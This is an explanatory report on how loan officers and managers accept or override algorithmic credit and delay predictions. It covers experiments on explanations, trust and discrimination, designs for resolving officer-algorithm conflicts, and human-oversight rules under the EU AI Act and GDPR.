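Saying that "most" managers kept their beliefs could describe very different situations, because a manager who already agrees with a prediction has no reason to change. Suppose 65 of 100 managers expect what the model predicts and 35 do not. If 20 of those 35 adopt the model's prediction, then 80% of all managers have kept their beliefs, but more than half of those who disagreed have changed theirs. To measure reluctance, a bank should count only the managers whose first estimate differed from the model's, and record how much each of them changed that estimate.

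Managers who disagreed with a prediction and did not change their view may have had good reasons, such as knowing about an election or a land dispute that the model's data did not include. They may also have been defending their own work, since a predicted delay can look like criticism of the person in charge.

An explanation may not overcome such resistance. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), people who saw which inputs an AI relied on changed their beliefs asymmetrically. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already thinks. A manager who blames delays on slow ministries may look at a chart of the AI's inputs, take the bar labelled "country" as proof, and ignore the rest.

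### Who trusted the predictions

Senior managers and people less familiar with AI were more reluctant to trust the predictions. Carter and Hersh call these the AI-reluctant groups. The two 2022 versions differ considerably in how they describe the effect of explanations on them:

| | April 2022 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of explanations on trust overall | 4.5% increase | No figure |
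| Effect on reluctant groups | 5–7 times more likely to trust the predictions | "Some evidence" of a stronger response |
| Perceived usefulness | Not mentioned | Higher with explanations |
| Perceived understanding | Not mentioned | Lower with explanations |
| Complex loans | Not mentioned | More trust in the predictions |

Between April and December, the title changed from a question about a digital divide to a statement that explanations help bridge a gap, while the main evidence for that statement became weaker. The abstracts don't explain the change. The later wording is the better one to rely on, and the large multiples are best treated as provisional.

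Those multiples may also be less impressive than they sound. Suppose the overall increase in trust was 4.5 percentage points and came entirely from reluctant staff, who made up a third of the total. For their trust to have risen sixfold, about 2.7% of them must have trusted the predictions without explanations and 16% with them, so five in six would still not have trusted the model. "Times more likely" may instead refer to odds, as it often does in statistical work. A sixfold increase in odds could raise trust from 30% to 72%, but then the reluctant groups could have made up only about a ninth of the staff.

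The response of AI novices is surprising given more recent work. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of human-resources managers who used AI recommendations in recruiting, found that people needed some basic knowledge of AI to benefit from explanations. It also found that people's ratings of their own AI knowledge can hide gaps in what they know. Carter and Hersh's participants described themselves as novices or experts, so some novices may have been modest and some experts may have known little.

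Managers trusted predictions about complex loans more, perhaps because they recognised the limits of their own judgement. In the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the algorithm's advantage did grow with complexity. But that company had made many thousands of similar loans, whereas a complex development project may have no close precedent in the data. Carter and Hersh also did not assign complexity at random, so the managers of complex loans may have been more open to AI to begin with.

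More trust in predictions is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency. Counsellors saw a model's assessment of each jobseeker's risk, and a treatment group also saw Shapley explanations. The researchers conclude that explanations can make people more confident about some options than others, regardless of how accurate the algorithm is.

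### Useful, believed or acted on

Staff who received explanations found the predictions more useful but felt they understood them less well. Carter and Hersh assigned the explanations at random, so the explanations probably caused this. Someone who sees only "75% risk of delay" may assume that the model reached that figure much as they would have. A chart with a dozen unfamiliar bars corrects that impression, so feeling less sure may be a sign of better understanding. *Knowing (Not) to Know* offers some support for this, finding that explanations reduced overconfidence mainly when they showed people that the AI's logic differed from their own.

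A manager can find a prediction useful without believing it, for instance by using the bars as a list of things to look into. People can also undervalue explanations that help them, as they did in Alex Chan's lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI*.

Believing a prediction does not always lead to action either. Suppose a delay costs the bank 100, and a visit to the project costs 10 and prevents a quarter of the delays that would otherwise occur. If p is the probability of delay, the visit is worthwhile when

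p × 0.25 × 100 > 10

which means when p is above 40%. A manager whose estimate rises from 15% to 35% has changed their mind considerably but should still stay at home. One who moves from 38% to 42% has hardly changed their mind but should now go. A manager who already expected a delay would have gone anyway.

Carter and Hersh's surveys cover usefulness, understanding and trust, but their abstracts don't include what managers did after seeing the predictions. A bank that wants to know whether such a tool improves its work would have to record visits, schedule changes and delays.

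### Risk ratings that managers can change

Harding and Vasconcelos had records of what managers did but no survey of what they believed. They studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US commercial bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard rated each customer from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager then set the final rating.

Managers often disagreed with the scorecard, mostly because they saw more risk. Among customers the scorecard rated 9, they left 7,671 ratings unchanged, raised 3,133 and lowered 1,304, in each case by one or two steps. Harding and Vasconcelos attribute this caution to the division of work at the bank, which judged these managers on the risk the bank took and judged separate loan officers on the business they brought in.

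A random forest trained on the bank's records reproduced almost 96% of the managers' final ratings. Leaving out the qualitative and categorical information, such as grades for how a firm's management had responded to a downturn, reduced this by only 0.6 percentage points. Much of what managers added was therefore predictable from figures the bank already had, and a better scorecard might have included it. However, each customer received more than eight ratings on average, so the forest's accuracy may partly come from training on other ratings of the same firms.

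The forest matched 91.2% of ratings in 2010 and 96.4% in 2018. Managers may have come to rely more on the scorecard, or the scorecard may have improved and left them less to correct. The records cannot show whether the managers' changes were right, because there were only 359 defaults and the bank often renegotiated loans.

### Were the doubtful managers right?

Carter and Hersh's abstracts don't compare the managers' beliefs with the delays that later occurred, so we can't tell whether the managers who kept their own view were right. We also can't tell whether the higher trust among staff who saw explanations reflected better judgement.

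A follow-up could settle this more easily here than in most lending decisions. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an article on the business school's research, points out that people who do not act on a machine's advice may never learn whether it was correct. A loan officer who refuses an applicant is in that position. At a development bank, the loan exists regardless of what the manager believes, so the bank eventually learns whether the last payment was late.

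When managers act on a correct prediction and prevent a delay, the prediction can look wrong. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 loans a 70% risk of delay if nobody intervenes. The managers of 50 loans believe the prediction and act, which cuts the risk to 40%, so 20 of their loans are late. The managers of the other 50 do nothing, and 35 are late. The warning then appears false for 30 of the loans whose managers believed it and for only 15 of the others, although the managers who believed it prevented 15 delays. To avoid this error, the bank could withhold the predictions for a random set of loans, ask the managers for their own estimates, and compare the predictions and estimates with what happened.

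### A model from around 2020

Carter and Hersh had their first results by 2020, so at least part of the survey predates ChatGPT. The model was conventional, and staff had to interpret its charts themselves. A current system could also read project reports and answer a manager's questions about a prediction. That might help people who found the charts confusing, but fluent answers could also lead managers to trust a prediction more than they should.

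Employees' familiarity with AI has also changed since 2020, when a self-described novice had probably never knowingly worked with such a system. A novice today may use a chatbot every week. A bank introducing a similar tool now would need to find out for itself which staff are reluctant, and whether they object to AI in general or to the model's predictions about their loans.

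## Overrides and discrimination against borrowers

A loan officer who overrides an algorithm may remove an unfair penalty or act on a prejudice. In Lu and Zhang's study, microloan officers narrowed a gender gap when they had rich information and explanations. But other studies show that people can leave an algorithm's bias in place or add their own.

Researchers measure fairness in different ways. Equal treatment means that two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, nationality or race get the same decision. Equal opportunity means that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. An algorithm that ignores gender satisfies equal treatment but can fail to provide equal opportunity, for instance if it relies on income and creditworthy women earn less than creditworthy men.

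### A lending game with two kinds of AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources (HR), to test whether they would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier played a game. Each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which an imaginary project turned into 300. They could return any amount to the lender and keep the rest, and on average they returned 108. The 705 banking professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The professionals'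 pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned. The HR professionals hired applicants for an arithmetic task instead.

A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used all six characteristics, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. Both AIs graded each characteristic they used and gave each applicant an overall grade. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

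### Did participants follow the advice?

The European Commission's summaries seem to disagree about whether participants followed the AI's advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that they were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

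The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, shows that both statements are true. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The 2025 summary compares the two AIs but omits how little either influenced participants. The paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without question.

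For the banking professionals, ignoring the advice was expensive:

| AI | Average points returned by chosen applicants | Average if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Without AI, they did no better than choosing applicants at random. The last column probably exaggerates what the AIs could do, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and had no separate group to test them on.

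The game also gave bankers little chance to use their expertise. Applicants could always afford to repay, so the bankers had to guess, without a credit history or a conversation, how generous a stranger had been. Bankers might pay more attention to an algorithm, or have better reasons to ignore it, when assessing real loans.

### Effects on gender and nationality gaps

Without AI, the participants as a whole favoured women and Germans over otherwise similar applicants. The banking professionals, analysed separately, showed no detectable bias by gender or nationality. The main results with AI combine both professions, so they only roughly indicate what happened in lending.

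With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared. Because the bankers had shown no such bias, this improvement probably came mostly from the HR professionals. With the generic AI, choices shifted further towards men. The conference paper calls this discrimination against women, while the results section of Gaudeul and colleagues' longer report calls it less discrimination against men. The reversal is clearest among male participants, who favoured women when deciding alone and men when using the generic AI.

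The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had not been biased against Italians without AI. German participants had been biased against Italians without AI, and the fair AI did not change this.

Even advice with little influence can create a gap. Suppose that, without AI, men and women are each chosen in half of the pairs containing one of each, and that an AI recommends the man every time. If people choose the person it recommends 55% of the time, they choose 55 men and 45 women in 100 such pairs. If they always did, they would choose 100 men. In this example, overrides prevent most of the AI's discrimination, but only because people disregard most of its advice, including the useful part.

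A more careful participant would have disregarded only the gender and nationality grades, which were on the screen. Participants came close to disregarding the gender grades, which had only a marginal influence on their choices, but the nationality grades had a clear influence.

Participants who had said before the task that they favoured female or Italian applicants chose them more often. These preferences had about the same influence with either AI as without one. The fair AI therefore did not restrain people's prejudices, but it also did not help them discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had considered a risk.

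Participants rated the generic AI about as fair as the other AI, despite the warning. In later interviews, professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A lender can't assume that staff who know a recommendation is discriminatory will object to it.

### Explanations that reveal a penalty for race or gender

An explanation can show a loan officer that the algorithm has counted an applicant's race or gender against them. Alex Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* tested how people respond to this in decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Chan recruited the 2,512 participants online (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*), and they were not loan officers. The study's registration lists the survey platform Prolific as the source of participants (Chan, 2025, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*).

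Participants considered two unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation and approve only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both. They knew the lender would act on their response if the researchers randomly selected it.

Some explanations mentioned only financial factors, while others showed that race and gender had also raised the riskier borrower's score. Those that included race and gender made participants 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to override the AI, according to the research library Altiorem's summary of *Preference for Explainable AI*. These figures imply that the override rate rose from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three in four participants still followed the recommendation.

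Approving both borrowers goes further than removing the penalty. A 90% risk means odds of 9 to 1. If race and gender had doubled the odds to that level, removing their effect would leave odds of 4.5 to 1, or a risk of about 82%, and the lender would still expect to lose money. Participants who overrode the AI may have wanted to compensate the borrower for unfair treatment, or may have lost confidence in the whole score. Chan's results did not change after adjusting for participants' estimates of how the loans would perform, which makes lost confidence a less likely explanation.

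### Choosing not to know

Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of those with a choice looked at the risk scores, but only about 45% looked at the explanations.

This choice depended on how participants were paid. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the AI's prediction but 8.8 percentage points (19.5%) more likely to avoid the explanation. This implies that about 54% of them avoided it, compared with 45% of those on the fixed bonus. When the experiment drew attention to the possible role of race and gender, the gap in avoidance was about 10 points.

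People who stood to earn more seem to have avoided explanations that might make the profitable choice uncomfortable, not simply to finish quickly. The difference between them and other participants almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. It also faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

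Participants in another part of the study disapproved of this. They could pay one cent for each dollar they removed from a decision-maker's earnings, and they took 13.3% from those who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for decision-makers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

Working loan officers have more at stake than a one-dollar bonus, but they also have training and professional duties that Chan's participants lacked, so it is unclear whether they would avoid explanations more or less often. Paying officers according to repayment discourages careless approvals, which was the aim of the Chinese small-business lender's new policy, but given Chan's result, it may also discourage officers from looking for discrimination.

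People can also skip explanations because they don't see their value. In a second experiment, Chan's participants considered a borrower whom an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They could pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. The explanation became more useful when they learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, because it would show whether this fact undermined the label. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial explained this reasoning.

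A loan officer may know that an applicant stopped working to care for a sick parent. But unless the officer also knows how the algorithm treated the gap in employment, they can't tell whether to correct the score, and could leave an unfair penalty in place.

### Preference and belief in microloan decisions

Officers' own biases can come from preferences or beliefs. An officer with a preference-based bias treats a group worse even when the officer thinks its members will repay as well as other borrowers. An officer with a belief-based bias expects the group to repay less often, and that belief can be right, exaggerated or wrong.

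In *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two at an Asian microlender whose officers worked without an algorithm. According to an earlier version of the study, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, the company received 311,200 applications between January 2015 and September 2017, approved 44% of them, and assigned new applications to officers at random.

In the researchers' model, the value an officer places on approving a loan is

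z × [pa − (1 − p)b] − c + noise

where p is the officer's estimate of the probability of repayment, a is the profit if the borrower repays and b is the loss on a default. The part in square brackets is the expected profit, and z is the weight the officer gives it. A preference-based bias enters through c, a penalty that applies whatever the expected profit. A belief-based bias enters through p.

Officers may reject men because they prefer not to lend to them or because they expect them to default, and a single decision is not enough to tell which. Repeat applications can separate the two, because officers learn how a borrower behaved on an earlier loan. If officers reject men because they expect them to default, the bias should shrink once a man has repaid. A bias that remains is more likely to be a preference. At this company, 53,503 borrowers applied more than once.

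The researchers found both biases, and both favoured women. The belief-based bias reduced a new male applicant's estimated odds of repayment by about 10%. For example, an officer who thought a woman had an 80% chance of repaying would give an otherwise identical man about a 78% chance. Women did repay somewhat better on average, so this belief had some basis. The preference-based bias put men at a further disadvantage that a good repayment record did not remove.

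The researchers estimated the effects of the biases using data from a month in which the company had approved every applicant, so they knew who repaid, including people whom officers would normally have refused. They simulated officers' decisions with each bias removed and compared the approval rates of men and women who repaid. With both biases present, creditworthy women were 9.7 percentage points more likely to get a loan than creditworthy men.

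| Bias removed | Change in profit, officers | Gender gap, officers | Change in profit, algorithm | Gender gap, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7 points | – | 7.5 points |
| Preference | +2.6% | 6.9 points | +2.9% | 6.2 points |
| Belief | +3.9% | 5.1 points | +2.4% | 7.4 points |
| Both | +6.1% | 2.5 points | +4.3% | 5.6 points |

Removing either bias from the officers' decisions made lending fairer and more profitable, mainly because more men who would repay got loans. But gender bias may not have been the whole problem. If officers were too strict with everyone, approving more applicants of either sex might also have raised profit.

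### Algorithms trained on biased decisions

The last two columns of the table show results for a boosted-tree algorithm. The researchers trained it on the loans officers had approved, and again on those the simulated officers would have approved with one or both biases removed. Trained on the real decisions, the algorithm had a gender gap of 7.5 points, smaller than the officers' 9.7. The comparison is approximate because the researchers tested the algorithm on only a third of the applicants from the experimental month.

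The algorithm did not fully copy the officers' bias, probably because it was trained to predict repayment rather than approval. The officers still influenced it by choosing which loans it could learn from, but this selection may have partly offset their bias. If they approved only the most reliable men, the algorithm would underestimate the risk of lending to other men. An algorithm trained to imitate the officers' approvals would not have this correction.

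The officer and the algorithm may share a bias. If both underrate male applicants, they will agree on many wrongful rejections, and nobody will have reason to review them. A low override rate in one group therefore doesn't prove that the group is treated fairly.

The researchers suggest that unbiased officers assess new applicants and an algorithm assess returning ones. When their simulation removed both biases, the officers had the smaller gap for new applicants (2.0 points against 4.0), and the algorithm had the smaller gap for returning ones (1.9 against 2.7). But the unbiased officers exist only in the simulation. With the biases the real officers had, the algorithm's gap was smaller for both new applicants (6.9 points against 12.3) and returning ones (2.1 against 5.1). Before following this suggestion, a lender would have to show that training had removed its officers' biases.

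A good risk score from an algorithm may change the mind of an officer who wrongly expects a man to default, but an officer who simply prefers to lend to women may accept the score and still refuse him. The study did not test this because its officers never saw a score.

### When a fairer override loses money

Removing bias raised profit in the microloan simulations but reduced the return available in the Commission's experiment. Bankers who followed the generic AI would have earned 19.8 points on each 100 they lent, compared with 14.9 if they followed the fair AI. The results can differ because lenders lose money when prejudice leads them to misjudge borrowers, but ignoring a characteristic that predicts repayment makes their predictions less accurate.

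The lender in the earlier examples gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, so its threshold is a default rate of 14.3%. Suppose applicants of two nationalities have identical finances, but 10% of the first group default and 16% of the second. An algorithm that uses nationality approves the first group and rejects the second. An officer thinks nationality should not count, so he overrides the algorithm and approves 100 applicants from the second group. If 84 repay and 16 default, the lender loses 120 (84 × 10 − 16 × 60 = −120).

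The officer was right in 84% of the overrides and gave people with the same finances the same decision, yet the lender lost money. Whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how much the lender should pay to avoid judging people by their nationality, which override accuracy doesn't measure.

Accurate and profitable overrides can also be unfair. Suppose 100 Germans and 100 Italians would repay, and the algorithm approves 80 from each group. An officer reviews the 40 wrongful rejections but looks harder for reasons to help Germans, and approves 16 Germans and only 4 Italians. All 20 overrides go to people who would repay, and the lender earns an extra 200. But creditworthy Germans now have a 96% chance of approval and creditworthy Italians 84%, compared with 80% for both under the algorithm alone. The unfairness lies in the 16 Italians whose rejections the officer left in place, and they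 do not appear in any record of overrides.

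## How a lender can organise decisions when officer and algorithm disagree

When an officer and the algorithm disagree, a lender can let the algorithm decide, let the officer override it freely, allow overrides only on stated grounds with a written reason, or send the case to a second person. Most lenders will need more than one of these approaches, because a small consumer loan with a clear score needs less attention than a large loan to a new business.

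### Letting the algorithm decide

Automation suits small, standard loans where an officer would only reread the data already in the model. Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants saw only data the algorithm already had, and even with the best signal they did worse than the algorithm alone.

The main weakness of automated decisions is in handling applicants whose circumstances do not fit the form. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of whom worked for lenders. One bank adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the rating system recorded him as having no income. Another expert pointed out that online forms often have no free-text field where an applicant could explain such a situation.

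A more accurate model doesn't help if the application form omits the relevant fact, so a lender that automates decisions needs a way for unusual applicants to reach a person. Khoei's findings on car loans suggest that the lender also needs some staff who can take over in a crisis.

### Letting officers override freely

Full discretion works best when officers know a lot that is not in the data and have little to gain from a bad loan. Many of the trade creditors in Costello and colleagues' experiment had such knowledge, and their adjustments worked best for private firms with little public information.

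Discretion also gives officers' habits more influence. An adviser told Züger et al. that staff in the credit department had turned down a sound business because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. One default is weak evidence about a whole sector, and a model trained on many loans may already take the sector into account. Officers with sales targets may instead approve too many loans. A lender that rewards loan volume, or doesn't check how overrides turn out, should not give its officers this much discretion.

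### Asking for a written reason

A lender can instead accept an override only on certain grounds. The evidence supports at least three: a relevant fact that the model does not use, an error in the data, and a self-contradictory recommendation, if the officer can resolve the contradiction with further information. An officer's more favourable reading of the same file is not a good ground.

The reason should state a fact and the evidence for it so that somebody else can check it, as in "late payments in March due to hospital stay, discharge letter seen" rather than "seems trustworthy". This arrangement suits applications near the cut-off, where one such fact can change the decision.

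Requiring a written reason for each override can fail because officers may give an acceptable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. The paperwork can also discourage good overrides, since a busy officer may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid writing anything. Costello and colleagues' slider made adjustments easier to document, and suppliers then made more of them and had fewer late payments. The slider may have worked mainly as a reminder, but the result still gives lenders a reason to avoid burdensome forms. The lender could even out the effort by also asking for a one-line reason in a random share of cases where the officer agrees with the algorithm.

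A fixed list of grounds will also miss some good reasons. An interviewee in Züger and colleagues' study arranged a home loan for parents on parental leave only because a coworker suggested processing it by hand. The list should include an "other" option, and the lender should read what officers enter there.

### Sending conflicts to a second person

A second review costs more, so it suits large loans and cases where the officer has a personal connection to the borrower. It improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell good overrides from bad ones. Take 100 proposed overrides, 60 of them right:

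| Reviewer | Right overrides allowed | Wrong overrides allowed | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Allows 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| Allows half of each | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The reviewer in the last row has no idea which overrides are right and halves the benefit of the officers' judgement.

This can easily happen when the reviewer sees only the file. In *Improving the effectiveness of the high-touch credit approval process*, Bramer (2023) studied Qredits, a Dutch non-profit microlender, and found that soft information was not passed on with the application, so the people who made the decision were not fully informed of the risks that loan officers had noticed. Bramer designed a way for officers to codify this information. A reviewer should at least see the officer's reason and be able to phone the applicant.

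Reviewers may also defer to the officer or the algorithm. The lender can reduce this by giving reviewers the facts and asking for their decision before telling them who recommended what. It should also have them review some cases in which the officer and the algorithm agreed, since both may have made the same mistake or have the same bias.

### When a closer look is worth the cost

A lender can use the risk score to decide how much human attention an application gets. A phone call or visit is useful only if it might change the decision, which is unlikely when the score is far from the cut-off.

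The lender in the earlier examples gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, so it approves applicants with a default risk below 14.3%. Suppose calls produce good news about half of the applicants who would repay and a quarter of those who would default. If officers call about 100 applicants with a 20% risk, they hear good news about 40 who would repay and 5 who would default. Approving these 45 earns 40 × 10 − 5 × 60 = 100, or 1 per call. Without the calls, the lender would refuse all 100 and earn nothing.

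| Predicted risk | Decision without a call | After good news | After bad news | Average value of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Approve | Approve | Approve | 0 |
| 12% | Approve | Approve | Refuse | 1.0 |
| 20% | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | 1.0 |
| 40% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

A call that costs 0.5 is worth making for risks between 11% and 22.5%. For a loan ten times as large, the gains and losses are ten times greater but the call costs the same, so the range widens to about 10% to 25%. It cannot widen further, because outside these limits the call never changes the decision. A large loan with a 30% risk would need stronger evidence, perhaps from a visit to the business.

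The calculation depends on accurate scores, so a lender should also send officers a few applications from outside the range, especially when the model is new or the economy has changed.

### Traffic lights at German lenders

Züger and colleagues describe a system of this kind for German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The bank's software combines its own data on the applicant with a credit bureau score and shows the front-desk employee a coloured light. Green means approve and red means reject. Yellow means there is no clear recommendation, and the employee passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently. Staff can therefore see which cases are borderline, which a yes-or-no signal would not show.

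Staff can depart from a green or red light in special circumstances. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the researchers' institute, HIIG, reports that front-desk employees may decide clear cases themselves only through such exceptions. An applicant with a red light and an unusual income therefore depends on an employee noticing the problem and knowing how to get around the system.

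Some employees also mistakenly called the software AI, while managers explained that it applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. That confusion makes it harder to judge when to override the software.

The interviews show how these lenders divide the work, but not whether risk analysts make better decisions than the software would. The researchers caution in their German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), that they conducted few interviews and that practice elsewhere may differ.

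### Loan evaluators who chose a different kind of meeting

A University of Twente study, *Out of Balance?* (2025), examined a lender that used the risk score to choose how to screen applicants. Its guidelines specified whether the loan evaluator should hold a video call or meet the applicant in person. The researchers had data on 20,734 applications and focused on 2,601. More experienced evaluators were less likely to follow the guidelines.

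Koefer's *Cutting Through the AI Hype* gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. Evaluators often skipped the video call for low-risk applicants and met them in person instead, particularly entrepreneurs who were over 50 or from migrant backgrounds. These meetings were associated with fewer approvals, even though the algorithm had predicted a low risk. One explanation evaluators gave in interviews was that they wanted to prevent applicants from taking on too much debt.

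The evaluators may have learned something important at the meetings, or they may have arranged the meetings with applicants they already doubted. Closer scrutiny of certain groups may also have given evaluators more chances to find a reason to refuse. Neither account includes repayment figures that would help decide between these explanations. The lender could find out by randomly choosing the type of meeting for some low-risk applicants.

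The study also shows why a lender should record departures from its screening rules. An evaluator who insists on a meeting may make a refusal more likely, even though they have not yet overridden the recommendation to approve.

The setting of a meeting may also matter. *The Impact of Physical Screening Methods on Microfinancing Approval and Default Risk* (Boeringa, 2024) compared meetings at Qredits' offices with visits to applicants' businesses. Office meetings led to fewer approvals, but default risk did not differ significantly. Office meetings may therefore have caused some wrongful rejections, though the two groups of applicants may have differed to begin with.

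### Recording the officer's view first

To measure what officers contribute, a lender has to ask for their decision before showing them the algorithm's recommendation, as in Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment. Officers should also estimate the probability of default then. Without a record of these first answers, the lender can't tell an officer who already agreed with the algorithm from one who changed their decision to match it.

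Asking officers for a first answer takes time, and they may become attached to it. The lender could ask for one in a random fifth of applications and check whether final decisions differ from those in the rest.

For every override, the lender should record the risk score, the model version, the reason and any change to the amount or interest rate. It should also record whether the override was an approval or a refusal, because the two have very different break-even points.

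### How many overrides are enough

If a lender knows the outcomes of n overrides and a share q of them were right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

With 60 right out of 100, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the true override accuracy is probably between about 50% and 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many overrides:

| Overrides with known outcomes | Margin of error at 60% accuracy |
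|---|---|
| 25 | 19.2 points |
| 100 | 9.6 points |
| 400 | 4.8 points |

About 100 overrides are thus enough for a rough estimate, but often not enough to show that overrides are profitable. If 90 of 100 loans approved by override are repaid, the true repayment rate could be from 84% to 96%, and the lender needs 85.7% to break even. At the same repayment rate, the lender would need about 190 such loans to rule out a loss. The real uncertainty is greater, because a recession can cause many loans to default together.

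These numbers make it difficult to judge individual officers. An officer who handles 1,000 applications a year and overrides 60 recommendations needs 20 months to reach 100 overrides, and the lender then has to wait to see whether the borrowers repay. Some of the 100 will be refusals, which have no repayment outcome. Among 20 equally good officers, one may easily look unusually good or bad by chance. A lender will usually learn more by pooling the officers' overrides and comparing the reasons for them, for example whether explanations of late payments predict repayment better than promises of family support.

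### Lending to some of the refused applicants

A lender can learn about wrongful rejections by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The microlender in Hu and colleagues' study instead approved every applicant for a month.

The cost depends heavily on whom the sample includes. If the officer and the algorithm would both reject applicants with a predicted risk of 40%, the example lender would lose 1,800 on 100 such loans (60 × 10 − 40 × 60). About 40 borrowers would also have a debt they cannot repay, and possibly a damaged credit record.

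A better place to start is with applicants whom the algorithm would approve and the officer would refuse. The lender could let the algorithm's approval stand in a random tenth of these conflicts. With 200 conflicts a month, it would have 100 loans after five months. Suppose the algorithm had predicted an average risk of 8%:

| Defaults among the 100 loans | Lender's profit | Likely range of the true default rate | Conclusion |
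|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +440 | 3–13% | The officers should have approved these applicants |
| 30 | −1,100 | 21–39% | The officers were right to refuse them |

This sample shows the outcomes of the overrides that ordinary records leave out, and each borrower has passed at least one assessment. To learn whether the algorithm and the officers wrongly reject the same people, the lender would also have to include some applicants whom both would refuse, preferably those just above the cut-off. If it selects one in ten of these applicants near the cut-off and one in a hundred further away, it must count each loan as 10 or 100 applicants respectively when it estimates the overall error.

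The lender should exclude anyone whom the officer refused because of suspected fraud or clear signs of financial distress. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but because they are easier to repay, they could make the officers look too strict.

Consumer law also limits such experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* explains that the proposal for the EU's new consumer credit rules stressed that lenders assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. Under the final directive, a lender may grant consumer credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A loan that the lender's algorithm recommended would probably be easier to defend than one that failed every assessment.

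### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and allows them only under strict conditions. A lender cannot avoid this classification by giving an officer the final say. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The Act exempts some systems with narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring normally does.

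Loans to companies fall outside this category under the draft, even when the lender also assesses an owner who backs the loan. Much of the small-business lending in the experiments would therefore not count as high-risk. A system that uses only fixed rules written by people, like the traffic lights in Germany, may not count as AI under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular case.

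The AI Act's text does not mention the opposite of automation bias, giving the algorithm too little weight, although officers and other professionals in the lending experiments did this more often. Training that only warns them about automation bias could make this worse. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A lender controls much of that context, including how many cases an officer handles and how it evaluates the officer's work.

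The right to override is also no guarantee against discrimination, as the Commission's experiment with banking and HR professionals showed.

These obligations do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the starting date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in technical standards and national supervision as reasons for changing the rules.

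### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

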